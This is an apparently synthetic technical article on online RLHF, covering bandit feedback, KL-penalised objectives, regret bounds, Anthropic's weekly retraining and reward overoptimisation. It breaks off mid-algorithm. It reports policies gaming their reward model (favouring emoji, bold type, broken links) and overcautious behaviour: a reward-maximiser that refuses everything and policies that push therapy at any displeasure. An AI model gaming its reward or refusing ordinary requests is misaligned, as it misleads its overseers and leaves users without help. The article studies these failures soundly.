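# Online RLHF: updating language-model policies from streaming preferences under bandit feedback and KL control

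## Updating a language model from a stream of comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text and has been trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). In the standard recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, people compare pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production teams rarely go through these stages only once. They keep revising the preference data and the reward models.

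In online RLHF, the model changes as judgements arrive in a stream, and the changed model writes the next responses to be judged.

### One turn of the loop

Each turn begins with a prompt, x. The language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and researchers call this distribution a policy, π. The system draws one or two responses from the policy and receives a judgement. A learning algorithm (the "learner") uses the judgement to adjust the model's weights, and the adjusted policy answers the next prompt. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this loop in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), using batches of 64 prompts with two responses and one choice per prompt, and updating the policy after each batch.

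Most reinforcement learning deals with long chains of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Lambert explains in *Training Overview*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that the usual RLHF formulation instead treats one prompt and one complete response as an episode. In this formulation, the response does not determine the next prompt, and the reward applies to the response as a whole. These assumptions fit a chat assistant only loosely, since the user's next message depends on the last answer, but nearly all the theory relies on them.

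A one-step problem of this kind is called a bandit problem, by analogy with a gambler who picks one of several slot machines and learns only what that machine paid. It is contextual when the learner sees some information, here the prompt, before choosing. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) combined contextual bandits with pairwise feedback. The learner receives a context, picks two actions for a duel, and finds out which one won. Their motivating case was web search, where an engine can interleave two rankings and observe which one the user's behaviour favours. This feedback is partial, because it covers only the two rankings shown, and relative, because it gives neither ranking an absolute score.

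A language model gets feedback on only a tiny fraction of its possible responses. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, and one judgement covers two of them. From here on, "bandit feedback" means feedback on only the responses that the system showed.

### From choices to rewards

To learn from a choice, an algorithm needs some assumption about how choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x,y) and that the probability of preferring y to y′ is

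P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The learner fits a reward model by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. This means maximising the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. Because the formula depends only on differences in reward, adding 10 points to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change the probabilities of the choices.

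A single comparison is weak evidence of which response is better. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), like other theoretical papers, assumes for its proofs that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with reward 0 still beats one with reward 1 in 27% of comparisons.

A general preference model replaces the hidden reward with a table of win probabilities, one for each pair of responses to each prompt. The only requirement is that the probability of y beating y′ and the probability of y′ beating y add up to one. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret each entry as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The table can contain cycles. Suppose a third of users rank three answers terse, thorough, playful, from best to worst; another third rank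 them thorough, playful, terse; and the rest rank them playful, terse, thorough. Then terse beats thorough, thorough beats playful, and playful beats terse, each with probability two-thirds. No assignment of rewards can reproduce this, because terse would need a higher reward than thorough, thorough than playful, and playful than terse.

Nobody in the example has cyclic preferences. Dudík and colleagues point out that a population's preferences can be cyclic even when no individual's are. This matters because psychologists have long disputed whether individuals ever have cyclic preferences, as Munos and colleagues acknowledge. The argument for the general model therefore rests mainly on the fact that any large preference dataset pools many people's judgements. Under this model there may be no single best response, so researchers look for a policy that no other policy beats, called a Nash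 policy, and learning becomes a game between two players.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

Once there is a reward, the obvious aim would be to maximise it. Xiong and colleagues give the standard reasons against. A policy that maximises reward alone settles on a single response per prompt and loses all variety, and any error in the reward model becomes a target. They mention the case of a "safety" reward whose maximiser declines to answer anything. RLHF therefore penalises departures from a reference policy π_ref, a fixed model that the developers trust, usually the one from before preference training. The learner maximises

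J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses from π. The KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how much one distribution differs from another. For a given prompt it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π.

The KL divergence is not symmetric. Measured from the policy to the reference model, it heavily penalizes the policy for producing responses that the reference model would hardly ever produce. It is also easy to estimate by sampling responses from the current policy and averaging the difference between their log-probabilities under the two models. The KL weight β sets the strength of the penalty, and many bandit papers write it as 1/η.

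The optimum has a closed form, and a few lines suffice to find it. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, goes through much the same steps. Fix a prompt and put the definition of KL into the objective:

J(π) = E[r − β log π + β log π_ref] = −β E[log π − log(π_ref · exp(r/β))].

The product π_ref · exp(r/β) looks like a distribution, except that its values over all responses add up to some number Z(x) instead of 1. Dividing by Z(x) repairs this and defines

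π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

In terms of π_opt the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_opt).

Z(x) does not depend on π, and KL(π‖π_opt) is never negative and is zero only when π = π_opt. So J is largest when π = π_opt. This policy, called the Gibbs policy, multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The last formula shows that J for any other policy is below the maximum by exactly β KL(π‖π_opt).

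Take a prompt with three possible responses. The reference policy favours A, the worst of them.

| | Reward | Reference policy | Gibbs policy, β = 2 | Gibbs policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Expected reward | | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| KL from reference | | 0 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

At β = 0.5 the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. They turn 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which sum to 2.79, and dividing by that sum gives the last column. At β = 2 the multipliers are 1, 1.28 and 1.65, which are too close together to change the order of the responses. A policy that always answered C would get the full reward of 1, but its divergence from the reference is log 5, about 1.61, so at β = 0.5 it scores 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. This is lower than the untrained reference policy's score of 0.35,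 while the Gibbs policy scores 0.51.

Developers can fix β or adjust it during training. According to Lambert, the first application of RLHF to language models used a controller that changed β by up to 2% per step to keep the KL divergence near a target, whereas developers now prefer a small constant. He also reports that developers are dropping the penalty when they train agents that use tools, as in the recent recipes for GLM-5 and the Kimi models. In many of these runs, the reward comes from a program that checks the result, and Lambert considers such rewards much harder to over-optimise than a learned model of human preference. The original reason for the penalty still applies when the reward is an imperfect estimate of what people like.

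### Regret

An online learner serves responses while it learns, so the quality of its final policy is only part of the account. Regret adds up the shortfall along the way. With π_t for the policy in round t,

Regret(T) = Σ [J(π_opt) − J(π_t)], summed over rounds t = 1 to T.

In the example at β = 0.5, a system that never learned and kept serving the reference policy would lose 0.16 per round, or about 164 over a thousand rounds. The regret of a successful learner grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per round goes to zero. The rate of growth makes a large difference. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14, before constants. Much of the theory of online RLHF consists of proofs about which of these rates an algorithm can reach.

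When a system shows two responses, its regret depends on how their shortfalls are counted. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) gives two common conventions. Average regret compares the best response with the mean of the two shown, and weak regret compares it with the better of the two. If the system shows A next to C, then on rewards alone, average regret is 0.5 and weak regret is zero. Dudík and colleagues count both actions. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws one response from the learned policy and the other from the reference policy, but its regret counts only the learned policy. This is reasonable when a paid annotator reads both responses. In a product, however, half of the text that users read would come from the older and weaker model, and the regret would not include that model's shortfall.

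### Offline, periodic and online training

Asghari and colleagues define three regimes. In offline RLHF, the initial policy generates all the responses, the judges compare them, and the developers fit one reward model and optimise one policy against it. Periodic RLHF divides the same number of comparisons into periods, which in their experiment were 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, each. After each period, the developers train a new reward model and a new policy from the starting weights on all the comparisons gathered so far, and the new policy generates the responses for the next period. In fully online RLHF, the developers make a small adjustment to the existing reward model and policy after each batch.

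Shorter stretches work better, but they take more computation if training restarts after each one on all the batches collected so far. With 3,200 batches in all, restarting every 400 means eight training runs that process a total of 14,400 batches. Restarting after every batch would raise the total to about 5.1 million. Incremental updating processes each of the 3,200 batches only once, which makes the fully online regime practical.

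*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses an intermediate design. Every few hundred steps, the reward model is updated with fresh grades on samples from the latest policy, and training continues from the current policy with the corrected reward instead of restarting.

"Online" also has a weaker meaning in this literature, in which the learner receives no new human information. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, use it for a learner that samples responses from its current policy but has them judged by a model trained on the same fixed comparisons as the offline learner. They trained policies both ways with the same loss function on four open datasets and compared them at equal KL divergence from the starting model. The online version generally won more often,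 and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets. This is surprising because both versions rely on the same human choices. Their ablations did not trace the gap to wider data coverage, and the gap persisted with larger policies.

This evidence is limited because the evaluation used a "golden" preference model in place of people, and the policies were well short of the state of the art even then. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) reports that training on a model's own samples does not always help, and treats the diversity and quality of the responses as separate factors. Sampling from the current policy seems to help in itself, but how much depends on the circumstances. It also cannot correct a judge who is wrong about the new responses. For that the learner needs new judgements, which it receives when learning is "online" in the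 strict sense.

### Who judges, and in what form

Comparisons traditionally come from paid annotators, who read two responses with some care and answer the developers' question. Annotators are slow and expensive, and *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) adds that their choices may be unrepresentative, or mistaken because they lack time or attention. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) consider a steady supply of human judgements out of reach for most open-source groups. They trained a preference model on public datasets and used it in place of people.

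Using an AI judge removes the wait for human comparisons. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model pick the better of two fresh responses at every training step. These judgements cost little and arrive at once, but the judge's biases pass into the policy. Much of what researchers call online RLHF also uses a model in place of human judges, including the DeepMind experiment, which simulated choices with a reward model trained on real human feedback.

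Live users supply many judgements on their own problems, but seldom comparisons. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) observes that real users are often reluctant to give any explicit feedback, so developers have to work with ordinary behaviour, such as accepting a suggestion, rephrasing the question, or leaving. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a method for learning from ordinary conversations, including users' complaints and corrections. Its experiments used a fixed collection of conversations, and it identifies continually updating a deployed model as the next step.

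The smallest useful signal is a single bit that records whether one response succeeded. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents whose weights stay frozen, lists common examples: a customer confirms that the problem is solved, an automatic check passes, or a reviewer signs off. In a comparison, both responses face the same prompt and the same judge, so the effect of an easy question or a generous reader cancels out. An approval of a single response mixes its quality with the difficulty of the task and the user's generosity, and the learner has to separate these by averaging over many cases or subtracting an estimate of the usual approval rate. But an approval requires showing the user only one response, and it gives a noisy measurement of the reward itself, which a comparison does not reveal. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues,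 2024) describes the same tradeoff for ratings in general, with comparisons being easier for people to give but harder for algorithms to use.

### Four difficulties

Under bandit feedback, the learner gets information only about the responses it samples. If the policy produces a certain kind of answer once in a thousand draws, a batch of 64 pairs contains one about 12% of the time, and the resulting comparison is noisy. Until enough of these comparisons accumulate, the learner has no grounds for raising or lowering the probability of that kind of answer. Theorists call this a problem of coverage, meaning how well the collected responses represent those that the learned policy would produce. Zhao and colleagues measure coverage by the worst-case ratio of two candidate reward functions' squared disagreement on any one response to their average squared disagreement on the reference policy's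 responses. If this ratio can be large, two reward functions may agree on nearly all the data and still recommend different policies. One remedy is optimism, which adds a bonus for uncertain responses so that the system tries them. The alternative is greedy sampling, which acts on the current best estimate and relies on the policy's randomness to produce other responses.

The data also shift as the policy changes. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes the offline version of this problem, in which a policy learns from the reference model's responses but then has to generate its own. Munos and colleagues show that the problem also affects the reward model. When real preferences do not fit Bradley-Terry exactly, the best-fitting rewards depend on which policy generated the responses, even with unlimited data. They argue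 that a model of pairwise preferences essentially avoids this dependence because it takes both responses as input. This is true with unlimited data, but a preference model learned from a finite dataset is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, as *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* points out, and the policy moves away from those responses as it trains.

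Because of delay, one version of the model writes a response and a later version is trained on it. The gap between them, measured in updates or hours, is the staleness of the data. The standard correction weights each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the new and old versions, but this ratio can become extreme for long responses. If the new version multiplies the probability of each of 500 tokens by 1.01, the ratio for the whole response is about 145. Lambert reports that in training tool-using agents, where a trajectory can run past twenty turns and generation and training happen at the same time, drift from the version that produced the samples has become a more serious cause of failure than drift from the reference model. Human judges lengthen the gap, since a user may discover only days later that code was wrong.

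Finally, the feedback can measure the wrong thing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey by statisticians, starts from the fact that judgements are noisy, subjective and different from person to person. More data averages out noise but not a consistent bias. If judges or the reward model favour bold type and emoji, an example that Zhao and colleagues give, the policy learns to produce them. This is called reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without the quality it was meant to represent. In both of their training regimes, Tang and colleagues observed the typical pattern, in which quality rose and then fell as the policy optimised its proxy and moved further from its starting point. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from that point. New judgements help correct the reward model's errors on responses that were rare in its training data, but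 they don't help when the judges prefer the wrong answer.

### Who pays for exploration

Dudík and colleagues distinguish two settings. In one, the learner explores for a fixed number of rounds and only its final policy matters. In the other, it explores and serves at the same time, and every round counts towards regret. Work with paid annotators resembles the exploratory rounds of the first setting, because an annotator loses nothing by reading a bad answer and the developer pays the same wage for it. A deployed system is in the second setting, because its users need the answers they ask for.

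Suppose such a system has good evidence that C is the best response in the example but only a handful of comparisons on A. It can learn more about A only by showing it to someone. If A is as poor as it seemed, that person gets a worse answer, and later users benefit slightly from the system's greater certainty. A system that receives a million requests a day and uses 5% of them to test doubtful alternatives takes this risk 50,000 times a day. If it never tests A, it may keep serving C indefinitely even if A is better, because its own data would not reveal the mistake.

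With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the Gibbs policy gives A, which has a reward of zero, to 18% of users even after learning is complete. These draws provide information about A without adding regret, because the objective defines this mixture as optimal, although the users who receive A still get the worst of the three answers.

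## Weekly retraining: Anthropic's 2022 assistant

Anthropic ran an early version of this loop with paid crowdworkers as the judges. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Anthropic retrained its reward model and policy about once a week on comparisons of the assistant's newest responses. The models are long out of date, but some vendors still deliver human preference data in weekly batches, over a contract of perhaps six weeks, according to the 2026 text of Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

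### The loop

Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with the assistant. At each turn they chose between two responses, from the same model or two different ones, and the conversation continued from their choice. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Workers relied on their own sense of what was helpful and honest. Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed the weakest preference on the scale. In a separate "red-teaming" task, workers tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two.

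The comparisons came in three tranches.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Starting model, showing the best of several samples (usually 16) according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF policies, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

In the online phase, the developers trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its responses. They added the new comparisons to all the earlier ones, trained new reward models on the combined data, trained new policies against those reward models, and repeated the process. Every round started from the original weights rather than the previous week's models. Bai and colleagues remark that this is an unusual sense of "online", and in the previous section's terms, it is periodic RLHF. Within a round, though,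 the policy learned from its own fresh samples, scored by the current reward model.

The loop had no bonus for uncertain responses. Training also tends to narrow the range of a policy's responses, which would have made each week's comparisons less varied. Anthropic partly countered this by deploying several policies at once, from different weeks and points in training.

The KL penalty had a weight β of only 0.001, and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually took away less than 0.1 points of reward. A difference of 0.1 points would shift a 50% chance of winning a comparison to about 52%. Bai and colleagues suspected the penalty was unnecessary. The optimum of the penalised objective mattered little in practice, because with β this small the Gibbs policy multiplies the odds of a response by e¹⁰⁰⁰ for each extra point of reward. The policy stayed near its starting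 point because the training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), takes small steps and the developers stopped training in time.

### What the online data changed

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online models to models trained on the first two tranches alone. That comparison was unfair because the online models had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test of two policies trained with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One learned from the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of the starting model's responses, and the other from about 15,000 comparisons in each of the three tranches. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy.

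The test rules out the amount of data as the explanation. It does not isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the winning mixture came from best-of-16 sampling, which needs a reward model but no retrained policy. Bai and colleagues also think the quality of the crowdworkers who judged the responses probably improved during the project, which would have made the later comparisons better regardless of which model wrote the responses.

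The newer responses were harder to judge. The final reward model correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices for 74% of held-out pairs from the first tranche, 70% from the second and 67% from the online tranche. Two good answers differ less than two mediocre ones, so comparing them provides less information, and the early data contained few such comparisons.

### Reward and the square root of KL

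Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the reward model's score rose almost linearly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. Doubling the gain in reward therefore required roughly quadrupling the KL divergence.

In their explanation, training moves the policy a small distance ε in some direction. Nobody had optimised the starting model for this reward, so it is not at a peak, and the reward changes in proportion to ε. The KL divergence is zero at the start and can never be negative, so it starts at a minimum, where its slope is zero, and grows in proportion to ε². The gain in reward therefore grows as the square root of the KL divergence. The three-answer example in the previous section fits this well. Lowering β from 2 to 0.5 raises the Gibbs policy's KL divergence sixteenfold, from 0.02 to 0.32, and its gain in reward about fourfold, from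 0.08 to 0.33.

Bai and colleagues conjectured that the line could be useful for monitoring in several ways. Developers could use it to estimate roughly how far a policy must move to reach a given reward. If the lines for models of different sizes are parallel, they could also use a run with a small model to predict the result for a large one. Bai and colleagues also suggested that a policy on the line is concentrating on responses it could already give, while a policy that departs from it might be learning new behaviour. They hoped this would help developers detect anything unexpected.

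However, the line is of little use for detecting reward hacking, because the score comes from the reward model itself. Bai and colleagues used other measurements for that.

### How a policy outruns its reward model

Anthropic split its comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. It then trained a policy against the first model and scored it with the second as a check. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first model scored the policy higher than the second did. The gap probably understates how much the first model overrated the policy, because two reward models trained on similar data can have the same errors.

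The gap arises because training changes the responses the reward model has to score. At the start, these are much like the ones it learned from, and its predictions are good. Training then raises the probability of high-scoring responses, including kinds that were rare or missing in the comparisons. The reward model still scores these, but no human has judged anything similar, so nothing in the training run shows whether the scores are right. Some will be too low and others too high. The policy produces fewer of the underrated responses and more of the overrated ones, so the reward model's errors on the policy's responses are increasingly overestimates.

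Even mild selection has a large effect. Suppose a reward model overrates 5% of responses enough to rank them above all the others. A random sample is one of these responses 5% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 16 samples is one 56% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 64 is one 96% of the time.

In 2024, Tang and colleagues measured how often a fixed preference model agreed with the simulated ground truth on an online policy's responses. The model's accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original comparisons.

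Anthropic's harmlessness training showed this effect early on, when many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers in the red-teaming task had always picked the worse response, so the data had examples of what to avoid but almost none of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Refusals and stock advice scored near the top of the range in the reward model's training data. The developers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Weekly retraining could not have fixed it because the online data contained no red-teaming comparisons.

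Crowdworkers also rated the final online models well below what the reward model predicted. Much of the gap came from a difference in prompts. In training, the policy added one response to a conversation that other models had written, but in the crowdworkers' tests, the competing models had written the earlier turns themselves. The one-step bandit formulation doesn't account for this kind of shift.

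### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is the name for the pattern mentioned earlier, in which real quality rises and then falls as training continues. Measuring it with people requires a great many judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. Its choices served as the training labels for smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

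R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each setting. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls back to the starting model's score at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy's own score kept rising, roughly in line with d at large distances.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy wastes part of the optimisation, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but under simple assumptions about the noise, the gold score never falls. They attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Larger proxies made b smaller, and more comparisons also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than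 chance.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the best gold score available at a given distance. It only made the policy stop earlier, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Anthropic also found that its penalty hardly mattered. These results suggest that the important choice in both projects was how far to let the policy move before collecting new judgements.

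The formula also gives a prediction for periodic retraining. Split the distance d into k equal rounds with a new reward model for each, and assume that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. Each round then contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

The gain from retraining is b·d·log k. Five rounds that together cover the distance at which a single round peaks would reach 2.6 times the single-round peak. This estimate is too optimistic. Under the formula, reward grows without limit as rounds get shorter, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down below some minimum distance. The estimate also assumes that the fifth reward model is as reliable near its policy as the first was near the starting model, which is doubtful because the accuracy of Anthropic's reward models fell on newer responses.

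*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao's curve to methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4. The curve fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, did about as well. These data therefore support the choice of d more than they support the logarithm.

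Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, account for the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. In their mathematical model, responses have independent, normally distributed rewards, and the achievable gain grows as the smaller of √K and √(log M), where K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons. The KL budget should therefore grow only as fast as log M. Their experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, against 80.3% for √M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for its exact form. They tested best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled responses, and trained no policies.

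This law assumes that the choice of which responses to compare uses no information about their rewards. Anthropic's weekly loop deliberately violates this by comparing responses that the latest reward model rates highly. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work. If the law did apply, Anthropic's online phase should have brought almost no improvement, because going from 96,000 to 118,000 helpfulness comparisons raises √(log M) by less than 1%. If the controlled test at Anthropic is a guide, which responses people compare can matter more than a modest increase in the number of comparisons.

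### Why sampling from the current policy helps

New judgements are only one advantage of the loop. As the previous section described, Tang and colleagues found that online training did better than offline training even when both used the same human choices, and they tested several explanations for the gap. Their policies and proxy models had 770 million parameters, and the gold model had 11 billion.

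One was coverage, since an online run generates more varied responses than a fixed dataset contains. They saved everything an online run had generated, with its labels, shuffled it and used it for offline training. This helped little on most datasets, but on the one from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models, the shuffled data came close to online performance. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that slightly stale data are acceptable.

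Better responses did not close the gap between online and offline training either. Offline training on pairs from the final online policy, which had a high win rate, produced a policy only slightly better than the starting model. Another possible explanation was that online training benefits from a separate preference model that better distinguishes good responses from bad. The separate model was more accurate, but among offline policies, accuracy at ranking pairs had little correlation with the quality of the responses they generated. Offline policies ranked 60–70% of the original pairs correctly and online policies about half or fewer, yet the online policies generated better responses. The gap also remained with a different loss function.

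Data from a policy close to the starting model did help offline training, and using it imitates the first stage of an online run. This is plausibly because a policy improves most from judgements on the responses it is currently likely to give, which change as it learns. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* found exceptions in 2025, as the previous section noted. Lambert, citing other research from 2025, considers data from the current family of models particularly important, but adds that the need for it "is not well documented".

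### The wait between rounds

Weekly retraining fits the reward model to the current policy's responses, but only once a week. Between updates, the policy goes through a full optimisation run, during which it can exploit any error in the reward model. A judgement collected just after a release takes about a week, plus training time, to affect the policy. Google DeepMind's later experiment measured how much a learner gains by updating after every batch instead.

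Restarting each round also repeats work, and the computation required grows with the dataset. If the 22,000 comparisons collected over five weeks arrived evenly, each week added about 4,400, so more than 96% of the helpfulness comparisons in the last round had already been used to train earlier reward models. The one-pass methods described later keep the computation per update constant.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, and the workers often preferred responses with broken web links. Retraining more often than weekly would not have corrected the workers' judgments, because each new batch of comparisons trained the reward model on the same preference.

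## How the KL penalty reduces the need to explore

Anthropic's weekly loop had no mechanism for trying responses with uncertain reward-model scores. Ordinary bandit theory predicts that such a learner can get stuck on a worse response. Suppose one response always earns 0.5, while another earns 1 with probability 60% and otherwise nothing. If the second earns nothing the first time it is tried, a learner that always picks the response with the higher average so far will never try it again, and will lose an average of 0.1 per round. The usual remedy is optimism, the bonus for uncertain responses mentioned earlier.

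Under a KL penalty, the best policy is random, so a learner that plays such policies keeps sampling responses it believes to be poor and can discover that it was wrong. Two groups analysed how this affects regret in 2025. The first kept the exploration bonus and proved that regret grows only as log T, whereas ordinary bandits allow no better than √T in the worst case. The second dropped the bonus and still reached log T, but with a factor that grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

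### Optimism with a penalty: KL-UCB

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an algorithm they call KL-UCB (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound"). It learns from ratings of single responses. The learner starts with a list of N candidate reward functions with values between 0 and 1, and the proof assumes that one of them is exactly right. Each round has four steps:

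1. The learner receives a prompt, draws one response from its current policy and observes a noisy rating.
2. It selects the candidate r̂ with the smallest total squared error on all the ratings so far.
3. It computes a bonus b(x,y) for each response, equal to a multiple of the response's uncertainty U(x,y) or to 1, whichever is smaller.
4. It adopts the Gibbs policy for the inflated reward, π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r̂(x,y) + b(x,y))/β).

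The uncertainty of a response depends on how far two candidates can disagree about it while agreeing on the past:

U(x,y) = max |r₁(x,y) − r₂(x,y)| / √(λ + Σ (r₁(xᵢ,yᵢ) − r₂(xᵢ,yᵢ))²).

The maximum runs over pairs of candidates, the sum runs over past rounds, and λ is a positive constant. With high probability, the regret is at most a constant times (1/β) · d · log(NT).

The quantity d is the eluder dimension of the list of candidates, defined as the largest possible sum of U² over T rounds, with each round's contribution capped at 1. It measures how much surprise is left for the learner if the prompts and responses arrive in the worst possible order.

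A single prompt might have ten responses, each with a reward of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 that is unrelated to the others. With λ = 1, a response contributes 1 the first time it appears, 1/2 the second time, 1/3 the third, and so on. Over a million rounds spread evenly across the responses, each contributes about 12.1, so d is about 121. If the responses share features that determine their rewards, rating one also provides information about others, and d depends on the number of features. If the class of reward functions allowed unrelated rewards for every new prompt, every round could contribute 1. The eluder dimension would then be T, and the bound would be useless.

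### Why the regret grows as log T

An ordinary bandit learner can also achieve log T regret when the best response leads by a fixed margin, but the constant grows as the margin shrinks. When two responses differ by about 1/√T, the learner cannot reliably tell them apart in T rounds, and its mistakes can add up to a loss of about √T. The size of the estimation errors gives the same rate. After t ratings, an estimated reward is typically wrong by about 1/√t, so a learner that picks the wrong response because of this error can lose about 1/√t. Over T rounds, these losses add up to about 2√T.

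With the penalty, a small error costs much less. As the first section derived, a policy's shortfall on the penalised objective is β KL(π‖π_opt). Suppose the estimated reward of each response is off by Δ(x,y). By the reasoning that Bai and colleagues used for the square-root law, the KL divergence grows with the square of Δ when the errors are small. In their 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues turned it into an exact inequality:

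J(π_opt) − J(π) ≤ (1/β) · E[Δ(x,y)²],

where the expectation is over responses from the Gibbs policy for some reward between the estimate and the truth.

In the three-answer example from the first section, with β = 0.5, overrating answer A by 0.4 causes a loss of 0.032 per round. The loss falls to 0.0069 when the error is 0.2 and to 0.0016 when it is 0.1, so each halving of the error cuts the loss to less than a quarter. An error that is the same for every response causes no loss, because it cancels when the Gibbs policy rescales its probabilities. This is convenient for learning from comparisons, which reveal only differences in reward.

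The squared error of a fitted reward function falls roughly as 1/t, so the loss in round t is about 1/(βt). Because the sum of 1/t from 1 to T is about log T, the total loss over T rounds is about (log T)/β.

This argument has a gap, however, because the squared error falls as 1/t on responses the learner has already collected, while the loss depends on the errors for responses near those it is about to give. KL-UCB closes the gap by adding a bonus b to the estimated reward r̂. With high probability, r̂ + b is at least as large as the true reward for every response. Zhao and colleagues use this fact to replace the unknown in-between policy in the inequality with the learner's current policy. The loss then depends on errors for responses the learner is about to sample, so each mistake that adds substantially to the loss also gives the learner a useful rating. The eluder dimension limits the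 number of such mistakes.

Xiong and colleagues studied optimism with a KL penalty in 2023 and obtained a √T-type rate. Their proof discarded the KL terms early and summed the bonuses, which fall as 1/√t, instead of their squares. The 2025 improvement therefore came mostly from using the penalty better in the proof. Zhao and colleagues also extended their result to tasks of H steps, such as a conversation of several turns. The bound for these tasks has an additional factor of H², which is 400 for twenty turns.

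### Greedy sampling

Wu and colleagues removed the bonus. Their algorithm learns from comparisons, and it works under both preference models:

1. The learner starts with the reference policy as its current policy.
2. In each round it receives a prompt, draws one response from its current policy and the other from the reference policy, and observes which one the judge prefers.
3. It refits its model to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood. Under the Bradley-Terry model it selects a reward function from a list of candidates, and under the general model it selects a table of win probabilities.
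4. It adopts the optimum for the fitted model as its next policy, as if the model were correct.

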